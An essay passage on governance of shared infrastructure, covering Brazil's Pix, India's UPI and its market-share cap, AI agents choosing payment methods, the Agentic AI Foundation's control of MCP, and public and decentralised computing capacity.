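Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. The bank runs the system that moves the money, keeps the directory that links phone numbers to bank accounts, and writes the rules. It required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join, so no large bank could keep its customers out. People pay nothing to send money. The Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that shops paid about 0.22% of a sale to accept Pix, compared with more than 1% for debit cards and about 2.2% for credit cards.

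Nobody profits from keeping people out of Pix, but the central bank that runs it also regulates its competitors. In June 2020 WhatsApp began offering payments in Brazil through Visa and Mastercard. The central bank suspended the service about a week later, saying it had to assess the risks to competition and privacy. It approved the service in March 2021, four months after Pix launched. The delay may have been justified, but it benefited the central bank's own system. In July 2025 the US trade representative began investigating whether Brazil unfairly favours Pix over American payment companies.

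Brazilians have some political influence over how the government treats Pix. In January 2025 the tax authority withdrew a new rule on reporting Pix and other transfers about two weeks after it took effect, because of a public outcry fuelled partly by false rumours of a tax on Pix. Brazilians have less influence over Apple. When Brazil introduced contactless Pix payments in February 2025, they worked on Android phones but not on iPhones. Apple charges other companies to use the iPhone's contactless payment chip, and banks earn little from Pix that could cover the fee.

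India's UPI lets people pay from any participating bank account through an app of their choice. It is less public than Pix because the National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned mainly by banks, runs it under the central bank's supervision. In 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled about 46% of UPI payments, and Google Pay about 35%.

In November 2020 NPCI announced that no app should handle more than 30% of UPI payments. It gave the leading apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to the end of 2026. UPI carried 228.3 billion payments in 2025, according to the consultant Zennon Kapron (*Forget disintermediation. Agentic commerce destroys banking pricing power. Zennon Kapron explains why*). At that volume, the cap would move about 48 billion payments a year to other apps. To enforce the cap, NPCI would probably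 have to stop PhonePe and Google Pay from signing up people who want to use them.

Meanwhile, NPCI held back WhatsApp, which might have competed with the two leading apps. WhatsApp has hundreds of millions of users in India, but NPCI at first let it offer payments to only 20 million, and later to 100 million. NPCI lifted the limit on 31 December 2024, the same day it gave the two leading apps another two years.

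PhonePe and Google Pay have less power than one might expect from their combined 81% share, because a customer can switch apps in minutes and still pay the same shops. The government also bans charging shops fees for ordinary UPI payments. This protects shops, but an app that earns nothing from payments needs a rich owner or something else to sell, such as loans, so the ban makes it harder for small companies to compete with Walmart and Google.

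### When an agent chooses how to pay

In October 2025 NPCI and the Indian payments company Razorpay began testing UPI purchases inside ChatGPT. If people come to pay this way, OpenAI will have some influence over a layer above UPI without owning any of UPI.

Kapron expects AI agents to make cheap payment systems such as UPI and Pix more attractive. He says American card issuers receive an average fee of about 1.81% of a purchase, and argues that people put up with it largely out of habit. An agent has no favourite card, so it would use a cheaper system if one were available.

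However, shops pay the fee, while the agent works for the shopper. Suppose a shopper buys $100 of groceries with a card that gives her $1.50 back. Her agent would choose the card, which costs the shop $1.81, unless the shop offered her a discount of more than $1.50 to pay another way. Agents could make such offers easier, but an agent's designer may have a contract with a card network.

Kapron also thinks Visa and Mastercard are trying to become harder to avoid by checking agents' identities, recording what users have authorised and handling disputes, whichever system moves the money. If they succeeded, agents could need a card network's approval to use Pix, even if Pix itself stayed free. Kapron leaves open whether the networks could charge much for these services, since the records of authorisation are becoming an open standard.

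### Who counts as a user

| Infrastructure | Owners | Who was kept out or had no vote | What opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis terminals | 14 of 24 railways | The other railways, and local manufacturers | The Supreme Court, in 1912 |
| Associated Press | Member newspapers | Members' local competitors | The Supreme Court, in 1945 |
| Visa, until 2008 | Member banks | American Express, Discover and shops | Federal courts, for the two card companies |
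| Swift | About 2,400 institutions | Banks under sanctions, and most other companies in part | The EU, for many Iranian banks in 2016 |
| Pix | Brazil's central bank | WhatsApp's card payments, for nine months | The central bank |
| UPI | Mainly banks | Most of WhatsApp's users, until the end of 2024 | NPCI |

The court cases make exclusion by user-owners look more common than it is, because co-operatives that let everyone in don't get sued for excluding people. About 900 co-operatives supply electricity to some 42 million Americans, mostly in rural areas. A farmer loses no customers when his neighbour gets electricity, so he has no reason to keep her disconnected. Membership doesn't guarantee much control, though. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance found in 2016 that at nearly three-quarters of these co-operatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted.

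The main danger seems to be ownership by users who compete with the people asking to join. Suppose the leading AI developers set up a shared register of trusted agents. They would probably welcome a bakery's ordering agent, because more shops on the register would make their own agents more useful. They would have less reason to welcome a new AI developer. If the bakery and thousands of other shops also had votes, they might insist on letting the new developer in, because competition could reduce what they pay.

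### Who governs the agents' protocols

In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block helped set up the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools and data. OpenAI and Block each contributed a smaller project.

Eight companies joined at the highest level: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No consumer group, union or association of small shops joined at that level. In foundations of this kind, each top-level member normally appoints a director, while smaller members elect a few.

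The foundation's board decides how to spend its money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept, but each project still makes its own technical decisions. When MCP joined, its lead maintainers, who had started it at Anthropic, could veto the other maintainers' decisions.

This arrangement is more open than AP or Visa was, because anyone can use MCP without becoming a member. Anyone who dislikes a change can also copy the published version and develop it separately, but the copy is useful only if others adopt it. If 400 shops switched to their own version and no major AI company supported it, the shops would lose the customers who came through those companies' agents.

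The contents of a standard can still favour those who write it. If a future version required each agent to carry a certificate from an approved company, whoever kept the list of approved companies could shut out a new developer, even though anyone could read the standard for free. The St. Louis railways could similarly shut out a newcomer while their bridges stayed open to all.

The foundation also has little say over how its members run their own products. It can't make OpenAI list a shop in ChatGPT or make Amazon admit an outside shopping agent. A dispute about either would have to go to the company, a regulator or a court.

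### How much computing the public owns

Public supercomputers could give people an alternative to the big cloud companies, but they are small by comparison. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 advanced chips. That year, xAI had about 200,000 chips at its first large data centre in Memphis. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend an average of more than £225 million every four hours in 2026.

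If Britain divided Isambard-AI's time equally among its 69 million people, each would get one chip for about 40 minutes a year. At 1,000 tokens a second, that would be about 2.5 million tokens. That would cover occasional questions to an AI system, but an agent working all day could use it up quickly. The basic allocation of computing that Huang and Manning suggest would therefore need far more public capacity, or public money to rent computing from private companies.

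The European Commission made a larger proposal in 2025, to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That sum is roughly 3% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Private investors would provide much of the money, so the contracts would have to define which decisions those investors could make. Otherwise, they might control access to centres that taxpayers had helped to build.

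Most public computing also goes to people who apply for it, usually researchers and sometimes small companies. This is a sensible way to ration a small supply, but someone has to decide whose work is worthwhile. In the United States, a pilot programme that began in 2024 gives researchers access to computing and AI models. Private companies donate some of these resources, including $20 million of cloud credits that Microsoft promised at the start. Researchers who rely on such donations still depend on the companies that provide them.

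Public computing can still be useful at this size if it serves people whom private companies won't. A university could use it to test a commercial model for hidden loyalties, or a small country could use it to keep a public service running after a supplier cut off access. A few thousand chips may be enough for those jobs.

### Decentralised computing

Entrepreneurs David and Daniil Liberman are building Gonka, a network for running AI models on chips that belong to many separate owners. In *We watched social media concentrate* (2026), they claim that an open network would make the big cloud companies "optional" and limit the power any one company could have. They are promoting their own product and give no figures for its capacity, price or reliability.

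Their argument can hold even if the network doesn't beat the cloud companies, since a slightly more expensive alternative still limits what those companies can charge. But the alternative has to be good enough to use. A hospital may not want to send patients' records to computers owned by strangers, who might be able to read them. Large models also need many chips with very fast connections between them, which are easier to provide in one building than across hundreds of homes.

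Liberman and Liberman cite Bitcoin as a success for open infrastructure. Anyone can help run Bitcoin by mining, which means using computers to compete for the right to add the next batch of transactions. But miners usually join pools to share the rewards, and the two largest pools have at times produced more than half of the new batches. An open network can therefore still have powerful intermediaries, though their control isn't permanent because miners can switch pools fairly easily.

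Control would also depend on how the network gave out votes. Suppose 10,000 people each contribute one chip and a single company contributes 15,000. If every contributor gets one vote, the company has almost no influence. But it could pretend to be thousands of separate people, so a network that can't check identities may prefer to give one vote per chip. The company would then have 60% of the votes and could rewrite the rules for everyone else.
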